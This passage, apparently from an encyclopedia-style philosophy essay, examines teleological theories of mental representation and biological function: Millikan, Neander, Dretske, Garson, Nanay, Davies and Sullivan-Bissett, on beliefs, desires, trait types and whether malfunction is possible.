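Neander and Millikan also disagree about what sort of thing a function can be. For Millikan, the function of a representation is always to bring something about. Neander argues that sensory systems have *response functions*, which are functions to respond to one thing by doing another. Nadia's visual system, for example, may have the function of responding to certain shapes by going into certain states, which carry information about what caused them. To find out what a sensory state represents, Neander asks what its producer is supposed to respond to, and consumers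 have no essential role.

Millikan objects that a belief can be true by accident, like the one about Dennett in the next room, and the mechanisms that use it will work as well as they would if the evidence had been good. She concludes that selection favoured producers for making true representations, not for making them in a particular way.

The example shows that a belief's origin makes no difference to its consumers, but the origin may still have made a difference to selection. A mechanism that reached the truth only by luck would seldom have reached it, so producers were plausibly selected in part for responding to the right causes. Suppose Nadia had mistaken a grey jacket on the trampoline for a heron while a real heron stood hidden behind the jacket. On Neander's account, her visual system would have failed to perform its function, but on Millikan's, her belief could still do everything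 it is for.

### What beliefs and desires are for

Ramsey's comparison of belief to a map combines two proposals, accuracy and guidance, which need not go together.

Kingsbury argues that accuracy can't be the function of a belief itself. On a historical account, a function is an effect that earlier items had, and corresponding to the facts is not an effect of a belief. But making beliefs that correspond to the facts can be a function of whatever produces them, so someone who thinks beliefs are for accuracy can treat a false belief as a failure of its producer.

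Millikan's own formulation is closer to guidance, because she takes beliefs to be for fulfilling desires and yielding other beliefs. Truth is then a historically normal condition for doing this. It is neither necessary nor sufficient, as two of Kingsbury's examples show. Someone who wrongly expects rain takes an umbrella, which happens to keep her dry when a water pipe bursts. Someone else is tied to a railway track with a train approaching, and all his true beliefs about his situation may not save him. We can add a third person, who correctly believes that her attic has seven beams and never uses this belief for anything. The proposals count failures differently:

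| Belief | For accuracy | For helping to fulfil desires | For both |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will rain (false, but the umbrella helps) | fails | succeeds by luck | fails in part |
| A train is coming (true, but nothing helps) | succeeds | fails | fails in part |
| The attic has seven beams (true, never used) | succeeds | fails | fails in part |

"Fails" here means only that the function goes unperformed. Nothing need be wrong with the man on the track, or with his beliefs.

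Some beliefs may have helped people despite being false. Kingsbury's examples include people's slightly flattering beliefs about their own abilities, which tend to make them happier and more confident. Another is a mother's belief that giving birth was less painful than it was, which may make her more willing to have another child. Flattering beliefs might make people feel good without anything using them as representations. But Kingsbury accepts that the mother's belief enters into her decision as a representation of what childbirth is like.

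If such beliefs helped when they were false, selection might seem to have favoured a rule that doesn't pair beliefs with the facts that would make them true. Kingsbury answers that the mother's belief would encourage her just as much if childbirth really were fairly painless, so its falsity isn't what makes it useful. Its content also depends on its place in a system of beliefs about childbirth and pain. This seems right about the belief's content, but it doesn't settle whether the belief has failed. If beliefs have the function of being accurate, it has. But if selection favoured the tendency to form such beliefs because it led to more children, the belief is also performing one of its functions.

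Millikan and Papineau agree that a desire's function is to bring about its own satisfaction, so a desire fails when it isn't satisfied. They disagree about where this function comes from. According to the Encyclopedia, Papineau holds that selection favoured the ability to form a type of desire because desires of that type had a certain effect, and that this effect is what they are desires for. He then uses desires to explain what beliefs are about. Suppose a desire for food and some belief together lead a man to go to the fridge, and going there will satisfy the desire only if there is food in the fridge. Then the belief is that there is food in the fridge.

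Papineau's account fits hunger better than it fits Nadia's wish for a photograph, because her desire has no past effects. The Encyclopedia gives a similar example of someone who wants to dance around a magnolia tree under bright stars with two carrots for horns. It also mentions the desire to smoke, which often leads people to smoke, although selection never favoured it for that effect. Papineau could reply that people build such desires from concepts whose contents come from older beliefs and desires. But he would then need a non-arbitrary way to decide which desires get their content from their own history and which get it from their parts.

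Even an old desire has several effects that selection may have favoured. Kingsbury takes an example from Papineau, the desire to eat something sweet. In the past it led people to eat sweet things, which gave them sugar and more energy and made them more likely to pass on their genes. All these effects are functions of the desire, so it is unclear whether eating a sugar-free sweet counts as fulfilling its function.

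Kingsbury looks to the desire's consumers, the mechanisms that use it as a representation. They combine it with beliefs about where to find something sweet, so it is a desire for sweetness, and the sugar-free sweet satisfies it. Digestion benefits from sugar but does not use the desire as a representation. Still, getting sugar into the body was also one of the desire's functions, and the desire has not performed it. A satisfied desire can therefore fail to perform one of its functions, so anyone who says that a desire has failed needs to specify what it failed to do.

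### Functions acquired within a lifetime

Dretske thought that learning could give an internal state a new function. His theory, as the Encyclopedia describes it, starts from a relation he called *indication*. A state R indicates a condition C if, given the background circumstances, the probability of C when R occurs is one. Where doorbells ring only when somebody is at the door, a ringing bell indicates a visitor. If squirrels start to press the buttons, the bell no longer indicates one. So a state can't indicate a condition that doesn't hold, but it can have the *function* of indicating that condition and fail to do so. Dretske held that states acquire such functions when learning recruits them to control behaviour because of what they indicate.

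A dog may learn to run to the kitchen when it hears biscuits rattle in a tin. The rattle causes a state in the dog's brain that at first has no particular connection with running. Because the state occurs only when there are biscuits, the dog gets a biscuit when it runs in response, and the state comes to cause running. The state now has the function of indicating biscuits. If a child later fills the tin with screws, the rattle will cause the same state, which will then misrepresent what is in the tin.

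Dretske once held that a creature can represent something definite only if it can learn. If the dog could detect biscuits only by their rattle, its state might equally have the function of indicating the rattle. But if the dog can keep learning new signs of biscuits, there is no fixed list of signs that its state could have the function of indicating instead. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so every animal ends up with a fixed list. The learning requirement also seems to imply that innate senses cannot misrepresent. In 1988 Dretske stopped requiring learning for content in general, but still required it for content that explains behaviour.

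Dretske's strict definition of indication is a further problem. If the tin rattles even once without biscuits during the dog's training, the state does not indicate biscuits and learning can't recruit it to indicate them, yet real training rarely avoids such exceptions. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, concludes that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails.

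In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, Garson argues that a trait has the function of doing whatever caused its differential reproduction or differential retention in a population. Differential retention means that some items last longer than others. Neurons do not reproduce, but some neurons or connections outlast others because of what they do. Similarly, an infant may keep using a piercing cry because it gets its father's attention better than a softer one. The theory does not require perfect correlation, or even copying. Garson considers the demand for copying arbitrary, because if selection by reproduction can explain why a trait is there and what would count as its malfunctioning, so can selection by retention.

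Without some restriction, this theory would give functions to rocks. On a beach, soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain, so hardness helps rocks last. But withstanding the waves is not the function of a rock's hardness, and a rock that erodes has not malfunctioned. Garson excludes rocks by saying that they do not form a population. At first he required only that the members of a population affect one another's chances of lasting. Neander then pointed out that rocks in a pile grind against each other. Garson added that each member must interact with many others, and critics replied that rocks do this when they tumble down a mountain or turn in a rock tumbler.

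The philosopher Peter Schulte suggested that members of a population must compete, by which he meant that the same act improves one member's chances and harms another's. A fast mouse competes with a slower one when it reaches a food pellet first. A hard rock that grinds down a soft one isn't competing with it, because the grinding wears down the hard rock too.

Garson thinks this is close but not quite right. An animal that fouls a pool while drinking helps itself and harms others without competing with them, and animals that help each other reach the water also belong to a population. He argues that a common resource is what matters. He now defines a population as a collection of individuals of the same type whose use of common resources affects one another's ability to use them, and so affects one another's prospects of persisting, surviving or reproducing.

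Pierrick Bourrat, another critic, objects that biologists use the word "population" in several ways, and may just mean, for example, all the wolves in Idaho. Garson replies that a boundary like Idaho's depends on what an investigator chooses to study. If functions depended on such choices, explaining mental representation in terms of functions would be circular.

The new definition excludes rocks, but it may not include everything Garson wants. Developing neurons plausibly qualify, because many of them depend on limited supplies of growth factors. It is less clear whether an infant's cries qualify. Perhaps they share the infant's breath, since the infant can give only one cry at a time, but it is hard to justify calling cries individuals that use a resource.

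Retention also can't explain the function of Nadia's belief, which is a few seconds old and has not outlasted anything. Most beliefs don't win out over rivals either. Someone who reads in an atlas that Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso usually believes it without trying out other cities first. In *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, Garson and Papineau discuss conditioning and neural selection as ways for minds to represent things that are new in evolutionary terms. These processes may give functions to Nadia's concepts or habits, but her belief still needs a derived function. In *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, Roloff defends derived functions against the charge that the traditional theory can't deal with what is new in an individual's life.

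Brandon Conley thinks derived functions make Garson's extension unnecessary, because a synapse that survives when the brain prunes its connections could take its function from the pruning mechanism. But the two accounts can disagree about particular states. Garson allows that the brain's reward system may have evolved to pursue things like food and sex, and may then acquire the function of pursuing cocaine instead. If a craving could only take its function from what the reward system evolved to do, a craving for cocaine that displaces hunger would be failing, but on Garson's account it may also be doing what made it persist.

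Harriet Fagerberg counts such conflicts against Garson's account. Garson replies that they are an interesting result and that they also arise on the traditional theory. In water striders, for example, selection between individuals may favour sexual aggression while selection between groups opposes it. If Garson is right, there may be no single answer to whether the craving has failed, because it fails when judged by what the reward system evolved to do but succeeds when judged by what kept the craving going.

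## Grouping states into a type without assuming their function

Historical theorists determine what a heart is for by looking at what earlier hearts did. They therefore have to explain what makes earlier hearts, rather than earlier livers, the relevant organs. In *A Modal Theory of Function*, Nanay (2010) argues that they cannot do this without circular reasoning.

### The circle

His objection has four steps:

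1. A heart has the function of pumping because earlier items of its type pumped, and selection favoured them for pumping.
2. To use this definition, we need to know what makes the present heart and those earlier items members of one type.
3. What makes something a heart is that it has the function of pumping. Actually pumping can't be the test, because a heart that has stopped is still a heart.
4. So the organ has its function because it is a heart, and it is a heart because it has its function.

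Historical theorists can't easily reject step 3. Neander herself had written that most biological categories can be defined only by function. For mental states, step 3 is teleofunctionalism, the view that a state is a pain because it has the function of playing the pain role. The state seems to have that function because earlier pains played that role.

Nanay considers two other ways of picking out hearts. One is by form (size, shape and colour), but hearts differ greatly in form between species, and even within one species a malformed heart is still a heart.

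The other way to group traits is by descent. Biologists call two traits *homologous* if they come from the same trait in a common ancestor. An eagle's wing is homologous to the foreleg of an ancient amphibian, so if homology alone fixed the type, the two would belong to the same type and the wing would have the function of crawling.

A historical theorist might therefore count only recent ancestors. But we put the eagle's eye and the ancient amphibian's eye in one type, so the same amphibian would have to be recent enough for eyes and too remote for forelimbs. Nanay thinks the only possible explanation for this difference is that selection kept favouring eyes for the same thing but came to favour forelimbs for something new. If so, what counts as recent depends on function, and the account is circular again.

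### Nanay's alternative

Nanay concludes that a definition of a token's function shouldn't mention other tokens at all. What the token actually does won't serve either, since a stopped heart doesn't pump. He turns instead to what would happen if it did. Doing F is a function of an organism's trait *x* at a given time if and only if:

- in some fairly close possible world, *x* does F at that time and this adds to the organism's inclusive fitness;
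- that world is closer to the actual world than any in which *x* does F without adding to it.

In the worlds most like ours in which the stopped heart is pumping, pumping keeps its owner alive. So pumping is the heart's function, and the stopped heart is malfunctioning. The second condition limits how many functions a trait has. Nanay's left foot could serve as a paddle, and in some distant world he is an Olympic swimmer and has more children as a result. But in the nearest worlds where he paddles, paddling makes no difference to his fitness. He accepts that paddling may be a function of Michael Phelps's feet and not of his own, because his theory assigns functions to individual tokens.

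Neander and the philosopher Alex Rosenberg replied in 2012 with the case of a man who can't digest lactose, as is normal for adults of his ethnicity. He would benefit if the mechanism behind his intolerance did digest lactose, so the modal theory seems to imply that the mechanism has this function and is malfunctioning, although nothing is wrong with him. More generally, if a future mutation would enable a trait to do something far more useful than it does now, the theory seems to imply that the trait already has that function.

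Nanay (2012) answers in *Function Attributions Depend on the Explanatory Context* that which worlds count as close depends on what we are trying to explain. If we want to understand a trait as it is, we hold its make-up fixed, so no close world contains the more useful activity. If we want to know which traits would do well in an environment, we hold the environment fixed and let the trait vary, so the more useful activity is a function. He regards this flexibility as a merit.

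If functions depend on our interests, that is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use them to explain minds. Artiga (2014), in *The Modal Theory of Function Is Not about Functions*, separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The first, which hardly anyone disputes, is that our interests may decide which of the pancreas's functions we mention, such as making hormones or making digestive juice. The second, which Nanay's theory implies, is that our interests also help decide whether the pancreas has those functions at all. Interests are themselves mental states, so explaining mental representation by such functions would be circular. Garson made the same complaint about populations that depend on an investigator's choices. The problem is relevant to Nanay (2011), *Function, modality, mental content*, which examines the prospects for explaining content with modal functions.

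Artiga adds his own counterexamples, which vary in quality. He argues that the theory makes pleasing humans a function of the nightingale's song, because people who like the song might feed the bird. This argument seems wrong, because the closest possible world is the actual one, where the song pleases many people who never feed a nightingale.

His case of a man with a damaged retina and a damaged optic nerve is much better. In the nearest worlds where the retina responds to light, the nerve is still damaged, so the response doesn't help the man. On Nanay's theory, the retina therefore doesn't have the function of responding to light, though it would regain that function if a surgeon repaired the nerve. A theory meant for judging defective states should be able to count the retina as defective even when the nerve is damaged too. Nanay could consider only worlds with a healthy nerve, but he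 would then have to say what makes a nerve healthy.

### Lineages in place of types

The historical theorist can do better by appealing to descent again. Before Nanay wrote, the philosopher of biology Paul Griffiths proposed that functions should rest on homological categories such as "vertebrate heart", which biologists can identify without knowing what the organ is for. The theorist still has to deal with the eagle's wing.

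Kiritani (2011), in *Function and Modality*, accepts that two traits belong to one type if they are homologues that selection favoured for doing the same thing, but denies that this is circular. Selection favoured earlier forelimbs for what they did, whereas a function, in the historical theorist's sense, is what a present forelimb is supposed to do. In *Modality and Function*, Kiritani (2011) answers a reply from Nanay by repeating that the account of types never appeals to what a trait ought to do. This seems right. A biologist could show, without assigning a function to anything, that birds with better wings left more young because they flew better.

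Neander and Rosenberg's 2012 paper turns a similar idea into a procedure. Trait tokens form lineages, and selection favours different activities in different stretches of a lineage. If selection favours doing F in some stretch, it gives the tokens there the function of doing F and also makes them one type, so neither the function nor the type depends on the other.

In the line from the amphibian's foreleg to the eagle's wing, selection favoured walking during an early stretch and flying during a late one. The wing belongs to the late stretch, so it does not have the function of walking. The line of eyes has a single long stretch in which selection favoured seeing. We therefore no longer need to define "recent" separately for each organ. The boundaries between stretches will be vague, since no particular bird was the first whose forelimbs were for flying, but this vagueness does not make the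 account circular. In *Two arguments for the etiological theory over the modal theory*, Leahy and Huber (2017) instead start from a theory of how traits lose functions and argue that it undermines the objection from types.

Nanay replies that lineages presuppose types. We can say that his heart is on the same lineage as his mother's heart only if we have already identified one of her organs as a heart.

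Capraru (2018), in *Note on the individuation of biological traits*, answers that we never have to compare a modern organ with a distant ancestor's. Sharing a lineage is transitive, so a man's kidney shares a lineage with that of a primate ten million years ago if each kidney along the way has the right link to the one before. A child's kidney has that link to its parent's if it grew through developmental mechanisms inherited from those that produced the parent's. We can describe this inheritance in terms of genes, cell signals and other chemistry, without mentioning what kidneys do.

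Some of Neander and Rosenberg's own earlier claims support Nanay's argument. Neander had argued that being for hearing is part of what distinguishes mammalian ear bones from the homologous jaw bones of reptiles and gill arches of fish. Rosenberg and Neander later argued that nearly all the genes in a developmental pathway can be replaced over long periods, so that only its function makes it the same pathway.

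Capraru leaves open whether they were right, because both arguments concern long stretches of time. We can link a girl's ear bones to her father's without defining "ear bone," and no pathway replaces all its genes in a single generation.

Every organ in the girl's body grew through inherited mechanisms, so something more must connect her kidney to her father's kidney and not to his liver. That connection must be the close resemblance between the processes that built the two kidneys. So Nanay is right that some sorting comes first. But this sorting relies on chemical and developmental likeness, and the account would be circular only if it relied on function. We use the word "kidney" to direct someone's attention to the right organ, but the two organs would be linked even if nobody had a word for either.

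### Doing without types

Paterson (2018), in *Doxastic Dispositions*, writes that the purpose belongs to the type *heart* and that individual hearts at most inherit it. This common assumption, together with step 3 of the objection, produces a regress.

Let H1 be the first organ in some line that pumped blood, H2 the next, and H3 the one after that. H3 has the function of pumping only if earlier hearts pumped. H2 pumped, but it was a heart only if it had the function of pumping, which requires an earlier heart that pumped. The only candidate is H1. Nothing before H1 pumped, so H1 didn't have that function and wasn't a heart. It follows that H2 wasn't a heart either, nor was H3, nor is any organ descended from them.

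The regress stops if we no longer ask whether H1 and H2 were hearts. H3 has the function of pumping because H1 and H2, two particular organs in its line of descent, pumped blood, and this helps to explain why H3 exists. H1 had no function, but historical theorists already say that about a new organ. We can then use the word "heart" for whatever has a history like H3's, so the type is defined last and isn't part of the explanation. Millikan's definition is already close to this, since its copying clause refers to reproductions of earlier items, not members of a type. Neander's 1991 definition needs the change more because it refers to parts of the same type.

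Descent from something that pumped is not quite enough. *Malfunction defended* adds three conditions on the ancestral item:

- It must have one of a set of structural properties, which rules out descendants of a different kind of thing that happened to do the job, such as a pseudo-lung that pumped blood.
- It must have had the property that enabled it to do the job. (Davies makes this a condition on present members too, and so concludes that malfunction is impossible.)
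- It must have had rivals, since selection needs variation.

None of these conditions requires us to know the item's function first. For example, H2's rivals were the corresponding organs in other animals of its time, and we can trace those to shared ancestors in the same way.

Doing without types also eases the worry, raised by Elliott's six mice, that gerrymandered physical types can fit the roles well enough. Descent leaves less room for gerrymandering because we can't choose which ancestors a mouse has.

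### Which earlier states belong with a fear of heights?

Marta steps onto a glass floor at the top of a tower. Her stomach lurches, she grips the rail and she backs away. Her mother once froze on a ladder, but that fright lasted a minute, and no process of development leads from it to Marta's. So it is not an ancestor of Marta's fright in the way that her mother's heart is an ancestor of Marta's heart.

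Marta may have inherited a mechanism that responds to a sheer drop by producing a state of this sort. Its lineage runs back through her mother's and grandmother's mechanisms, and Capraru's links apply to it as well as they do to kidneys. Each fright belongs to the lineage only through the mechanism that produced it. Suppose selection favoured the mechanism because its states made people back away from edges, while some of their rivals fell. Marta's state then has the derived function of making her back away from this edge.

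We can classify Marta's state without first calling it "fear". We pick out whatever is now making her back away, find the mechanism that produced it, and trace that mechanism back through her ancestors. We then ask which effects of the states it produced helped those ancestors leave descendants. Those states made them back away from drops, which prevented falls, and we call Marta's state a fear of heights only once we know this.

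The search could also prove us wrong. Suppose Marta's state is actually dizziness, which comes from her sense of balance and makes her grip the rail and back away just as fear would. Her state then has a different lineage from fear, even if she and everyone watching would call it fear.

Deciding how much of her brain to count as the mechanism is harder. She may have a mechanism that responds only to drops, or just a general one that responds to drops, snakes and angry dogs. If she has only the general one, her state belongs to a lineage of fears, and nothing in her ancestry separates fears of heights from the rest. Her state would then be a fear *of heights* because of its content, which depends on what this particular state is a response to.

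Biologists face the same difficulty when they divide an organism into traits. DiFrisco and Ramsey (2023), in *Adaptationism and Trait Individuation*, find that biologists have no systematic and principled way to do this, and that the choice of criteria can decide whether most traits turn out to be adaptations. Because of this uncertainty, the historical test may give no single answer about how narrow a type is, though the uncertainty doesn't make the test circular.

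### Learned states and beliefs

Marta's brother has feared heights only since he fell out of a hayloft at age nine. If he acquired the fear entirely by learning, it does not descend from earlier fears of heights. The relevant lineage may be that of his learning mechanism, which can give the fear a derived function.

Garson would look instead at which connections in the boy's brain outlasted others, and why. But his definition of a population refers to individuals "of the same type", so Nanay's question comes up again. For synapses the answer is easy, because an anatomist can recognise one by its structure. It is much less clear what makes two habits, or two of an infant's cries, the same type if we can't mention what they are for.

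A belief that nobody has held before, such as Nadia's about the heron, is even less like the heart. The lineage accounts of Griffiths, Kiritani, Neander and Rosenberg, and Capraru apply to the mechanisms that produced the belief, and the belief gets its function from those mechanisms. Nanay's theory requires no ancestors, so it would apply to the belief directly, but it would also make the belief's function depend on what somebody wanted to explain.

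For the broad type *belief*, the lineage of the producer may not be enough, because the mechanisms that produce beliefs may also produce guesses, suppositions and daydreams. To tell these apart, we also have to look at the lineages of the consumers, the mechanisms that use these products. The mechanisms that guide action may have come to rely on some products and not others because doing so helped their earlier owners get what they needed. We can then group beliefs without assuming their function, provided that the products the consumers relied on differ from the rest in something other than function, such as their structure or how the producer makes them. Hearts don't require this extra step, because the process that builds a heart doesn't also build other kinds of things that we would have to tell apart from hearts.

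## Deciding whether a defective state belongs to the type

We can trace lineages to work out which earlier organs set the standard for a present heart. A historical theorist must also show that an organ that can't do what those organs did still belongs to the same type. In 2000 the philosopher Paul Sheldon Davies argued that nobody can show this, because historical theories, when stated carefully, make malfunction impossible.

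If Davies is right, the historical test loses its main advantage, which was that a heart or a belief could fail completely and still be a heart or a belief. Losing this would seriously weaken any theory of function because, as Barandiaran (2025) argues in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, a notion of function that leaves no room for failure adds nothing to a plain description of what happens.

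### Davies's dilemma

Davies starts from five conditions that he thinks every selected-effects theorist must accept in some form. A trait T has the function of doing F in a kind of organism, in a given environment, if and only if:

1. past instances of T in those organisms did F in that environment;
2. T was heritable;
3. doing F made organisms with T better able to meet the demands of the environment than organisms without T;
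4. organisms with T therefore reproduced at a higher rate over the long run;
5. this difference in reproduction caused the organisms, and hence tokens of T, to persist or multiply.

Nothing here explicitly requires a present token of T to be able to do F, but Davies argues that the requirement follows from what "T" has to mean.

Davies's example is the peppered moth. Before 1850, about 99 per cent of the moths near Manchester had pale wings, which hid them from birds on lichen-covered tree trunks. Then soot killed the lichen and darkened the bark, and by the end of the century about 99 per cent of the moths were dark. Davies calls wing colour a *generic trait type*, which includes all the variants that selection could act on. Dark wings are a *selected functional type*, which includes only the successful variant, the one with the property that selection favoured.

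If "T" means wing colour in general, Condition 3 makes no sense, because it compares moths that have T with moths that lack it, and every moth has some wing colour. Pale wings would also count as wings that are supposed to hide a moth on sooty bark and fail to, when they are really a rival variant that lost out to dark wings, not broken dark wings.

Suppose instead that "T" means dark wings. Conditions 1 to 4 are now met, but "T" must keep its meaning in condition 5, so the tokens that persist are also dark wings. If a moth inherits the genes for dark wings but emerges pale because of a pigment defect, its wings are not a token of T. They don't have the function of hiding the moth on soot, so they can't fail to perform it. Likewise, a heart that can't pump lacks the property that selection favoured in hearts, so it isn't a token of the type whose function is pumping.

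Davies concludes that historical theorists should also require the token itself to have the property that selection favoured. Their theory would then be no better than Cummins's at accounting for a defective heart. Davies is content with that result because he thinks naturalists should give up the notion of malfunction. *Norms of Nature*, Metapsychology's review of the book in which he developed the case, describes the view he opposes, that we can judge objectively that something has gone wrong when a heart can't pump.

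### Selection works on averages

Franssen (2009), in *The inherent normativity of functions in biology and technology*, replies that Davies reads the conditions too strictly, as applying to every past token of T and every organism that had one. Selection can favour a trait that does not benefit every organism that has it, as Neander had already pointed out, so the conditions need only hold on average.

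In a hypothetical case, 1,000 moths have the genes for dark wings, but 20 of them emerge pale because of a fault in development. Birds spare 700 of the 980 dark moths and 8 of the 20 faulty ones, so 708 survive. Of another 1,000 moths with the genes for pale wings, 400 survive. Selection favours the first group as a whole, including its faulty moths, so a type it favours can include members that lack the helpful property.

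This shows that a successful type can include members that fail. It doesn't explain why the 20 faulty moths belong with the dark moths and not with the ordinary pale ones, which they resemble. The example groups them by their genes, and we need a reason to do so before we can calculate any average.

According to *In search of conceptual bridges* (Saborido, Mossio and Ruiz-Mirazo 2010), Franssen holds that the normative side of functions comes from human intentions, so he is not defending the historical view of norms. One can therefore reject Davies's argument and still doubt that selection sets standards.

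### Damage that comes later

Davies applies his conclusion both to items that have lost a capacity and to items that never had it. Ema Sullivan-Bissett, who defends historical malfunction, points out that his argument doesn't support that conclusion for items that have lost the capacity.

A heart that pumps for sixty years and then stops after a heart attack once had the property that selection favoured, so it was a token of T even on the narrow reading. To exclude it now, Davies needs the further premise that an item stays in the type only while it keeps the property. He asserts this without arguing for it, and none of the five conditions implies it.

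Some categories do work as Davies supposes. A person stops being a teenager at twenty, but a graduate who has forgotten everything she learned is still a graduate. Davies treats "heart" like "teenager", while the historical theorist treats it like "graduate". The requirement that "T" keep one meaning throughout is no reason to prefer either treatment. Davies claims that malfunction is impossible, so he needs to argue for treating "heart" his way.

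Losing a capacity isn't always a malfunction. Adults no longer have an infant's instinct to suckle, for example, and nothing is wrong with them. According to Sullivan-Bissett, this is because adults are not in the historically normal circumstances for suckling.

An item must also keep some of its structure to remain a member of its type. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, remarks that it would be hard to keep calling a television a television after somebody had smashed it into a thousand pieces with a jackhammer. The television once showed programmes, so having once had the capacity can't be enough.

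### Defects present from the start

Some hearts are defective before birth and have never had the capacity that selection favoured. A theory that couldn't count them as hearts would leave out many of the malformed organs that Millikan and Neander wanted to include. For these cases Sullivan-Bissett proposes a definition with two conditions, one on the present item and one on its ancestry. (The three requirements on ancestral items that came up in connection with lineages belong to the second.) A token *t* is a member of a functional kind K, and has the function of doing F, if and only if:

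- **(a)** *t* has one of a set S of intrinsic structural properties; and
- **(b)** *t* stands in a causal historical relation to at least one earlier token that
  - (i) had one of the properties in S,
  - (ii) had one of another set of properties, Q, that were responsible for its doing F, and
  - (iii) owed its selection to doing F.

The ancestral heart must have had a property from Q, which enabled it to pump. The present heart needs only a property from S, and some properties in S don't enable a heart to pump.

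This gives Sullivan-Bissett a way out of the dilemma. In conditions 1 to 4, "T" can refer to hearts that could pump. In condition 5, it can refer to a wider type, whose members satisfy (a) and (b). The meaning changes, but she specifies both meanings, and the causal story supports the change. Hearts that pumped helped their owners to reproduce, and the owners passed on a way of building hearts that sometimes produces one that can't pump.

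She suggests deciding which structures are in S by looking at gene expression, the process by which cells use the information in a gene to make a product such as a protein. An organ qualifies if the gene expression behind it was close enough to the process that built ancestral hearts to count as a "reasonable attempt" at a similar organ. She means "attempt" as a metaphor, since natural selection doesn't attempt anything.

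Her example is Holt-Oram syndrome, which affects about one person in 100,000 and is caused by a mutation in a single gene, TBX5. Most such mutations prevent cells from making a protein that switches on other genes needed to build the heart and upper limbs. People with the syndrome have deformed upper limbs and often a hole in the wall between the left and right sides of the heart. Condition (a) holds because only one gene is defective and the rest of the process has produced something with most of the structure of a heart. Condition (b) holds because the organ descends from hearts that selection favoured for pumping. The organ is therefore a heart, though it malfunctions.

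Suppose development goes so badly wrong that it leaves only a shapeless lump of tissue in the chest. The lump has the same ancestors as the heart would have had, so it satisfies (b), but its structure is too different from that of any ancestral heart to satisfy (a). It has no function, so it can't malfunction, and its owner has no heart. Condition (a) is also needed to exclude a person's lungs, which are causally connected to ancestral hearts because the ancestors who passed on the lungs had hearts.

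| Item | Satisfies (a) | Satisfies (b) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart stopped by a heart attack | yes | yes | heart, malfunctioning |
| Heart in Holt-Oram syndrome | yes | yes | heart, malfunctioning |
| Shapeless lump in the chest | no | yes | not a heart |
| Lung | no | yes | not a heart |
| First organ that ever pumped blood | yes | no | no function yet |

Holt-Oram syndrome is an easier test than Davies's argument requires, because the affected hearts still pump, though less well. Barandiaran would call such an organ *subfunctional* because it contributes what the body needs but not at the required rate. A harder case would be a heart whose chambers and vessels formed normally but whose muscle never contracted because of one faulty protein. Sullivan-Bissett's account can also count this as a heart, since condition (a) concerns how the organ is built rather than what it can do.

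The same repair works for a weaker kind of historical theory. David Buller treats Neander's and Millikan's definitions as versions of a strong theory, on which a trait has a function only if there was selection for it. On the weak theory, a trait has a function if it was heritable and contributed to ancestors' fitness, even if there were no rival variants. Davies extends his argument to the weak theory, saying that its categories also include only items that have whatever made their ancestors successful. Sullivan-Bissett replaces (b)(iii) with the requirement that the ancestral item contributed to fitness by doing F, and keeps the other conditions.

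### How much malformation is too much?

Sullivan-Bissett says that the width of the permitted range depends on which physical features natural selection selects, so we need empirical evidence to settle it. But this can't be the whole answer, because a heart that never beats and a shapeless lump are equally fatal. Selection therefore acts against both equally and can't explain the line between them. Her word for the lump, "useless", is misleading because it also describes the heart that never beats. The heart differs from the lump because the process that built it was much more like the process that built its ancestors, and likeness comes in degrees.

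Barandiaran's account doesn't depend on ancestors, but it would have the same problem. He holds that the standard for a part comes from what the other parts of a self-maintaining system need from it. The other organs need blood to circulate at a certain rate. But they need this just as much when there is only a lump where the heart should be, so we can't use that need to tell whether the lump is a heart that does nothing or isn't a heart.

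Millikan thinks it would be a mistake to remove the vagueness, because sharp definitions are of little use where nature has no sharp boundaries. This seems right for organs. There may be no fact about whether some badly malformed organ is a heart, but there are clear cases on both sides, including clear cases of hearts that don't work. A blurred boundary doesn't support Davies's conclusion that no such hearts exist. Nor does the vagueness make every defective heart a borderline case, since one with a single faulty protein may clearly be a heart even though it never beats.

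A lineage can also stop setting a standard over time. Suppose some fish settle in a dark cave. The first to hatch blind has defective eyes, but after thousands of generations without light, its descendants' useless eyes are better described as vestiges. Davies allows for this by requiring the ancestors' success to be recent. Millikan agrees that it would be confusing to give a function to a vestige that can no longer perform it, but she doesn't want to deny a trait its function merely because the trait now rarely performs it. For example, a human infant who falls into very cold water stops breathing and goes into a kind of hibernation. Selection may well have favoured that response, and Millikan is willing to say it still has its function, even though infants now hardly ever need it.

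### Structure, production and the irradiated heart

Sullivan-Bissett argues that historical theorists have always relied on some structural condition like (a). Adding such a condition may seem to conflict with the historical view, because Millikan had written that the right kind of history is "sufficient to set the norms". But in her 1984 book, Millikan admitted malformed items to a category if the explanation of how they came about approximated the historically normal explanation to some degree, which she left undefined. Carolyn Price, another historical theorist, grouped devices that the same genetic mechanisms had produced "in (more or less) the same way".

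These formulas compare how things were produced, whereas condition (a) concerns their structure. The two criteria usually agree, but not in Millikan's example of a child who pronounces "sin" like "thin". The sound has exactly the structure of "thin", but because the child was copying earlier tokens of "sin", she has mispronounced "sin" rather than correctly said "thin". For words, then, production is a better guide to type than structure. Price would give it priority for organs too. But production alone can't account for the smashed television, which left the assembly line in perfect order.

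The best view seems to be that how an item was produced determines whether it enters the type, and that it then remains a member as long as enough of its structure survives. How an item was produced is part of its history, so the only non-historical requirement is that something must remain for the standard to apply to. This is compatible with Millikan's claim, which was about what sets the standard.

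Sullivan-Bissett and Millikan disagree about whether a heart malfunctions if radiation poisoning has changed gene expression and left the heart unable to pump without artificial help. Sullivan-Bissett counts it as a malfunctioning heart if the gene expression was still within the permitted range, whatever caused the disturbance. Millikan would say that the heart developed in conditions that were not historically normal, but not that it malfunctions. She has come to think that true malfunction is very rare, if it happens at all. Both can call the organ a heart, so their dispute is about how to describe the failure. Sullivan-Bissett later resisted the diagnosis of malfunction for delusions, as the title of *Monothematic Delusions are Misfunctioning Beliefs* indicates.

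None of this answers Davies's deeper objection. He doesn't see why the process that preserved a trait should set any standard for later tokens of it. Sullivan-Bissett leaves this aside, since she aims only to show that historical theories can allow for malfunction on their own terms. On Millikan's thin sense of "norm", there is little left to explain, because "a heart is supposed to pump" just means that it belongs to a lineage that exists because earlier members pumped. Anyone who wants "malfunction" to mean more than failing to do what those earlier members did should side with Davies.

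### Damaged mechanisms and the beliefs they make

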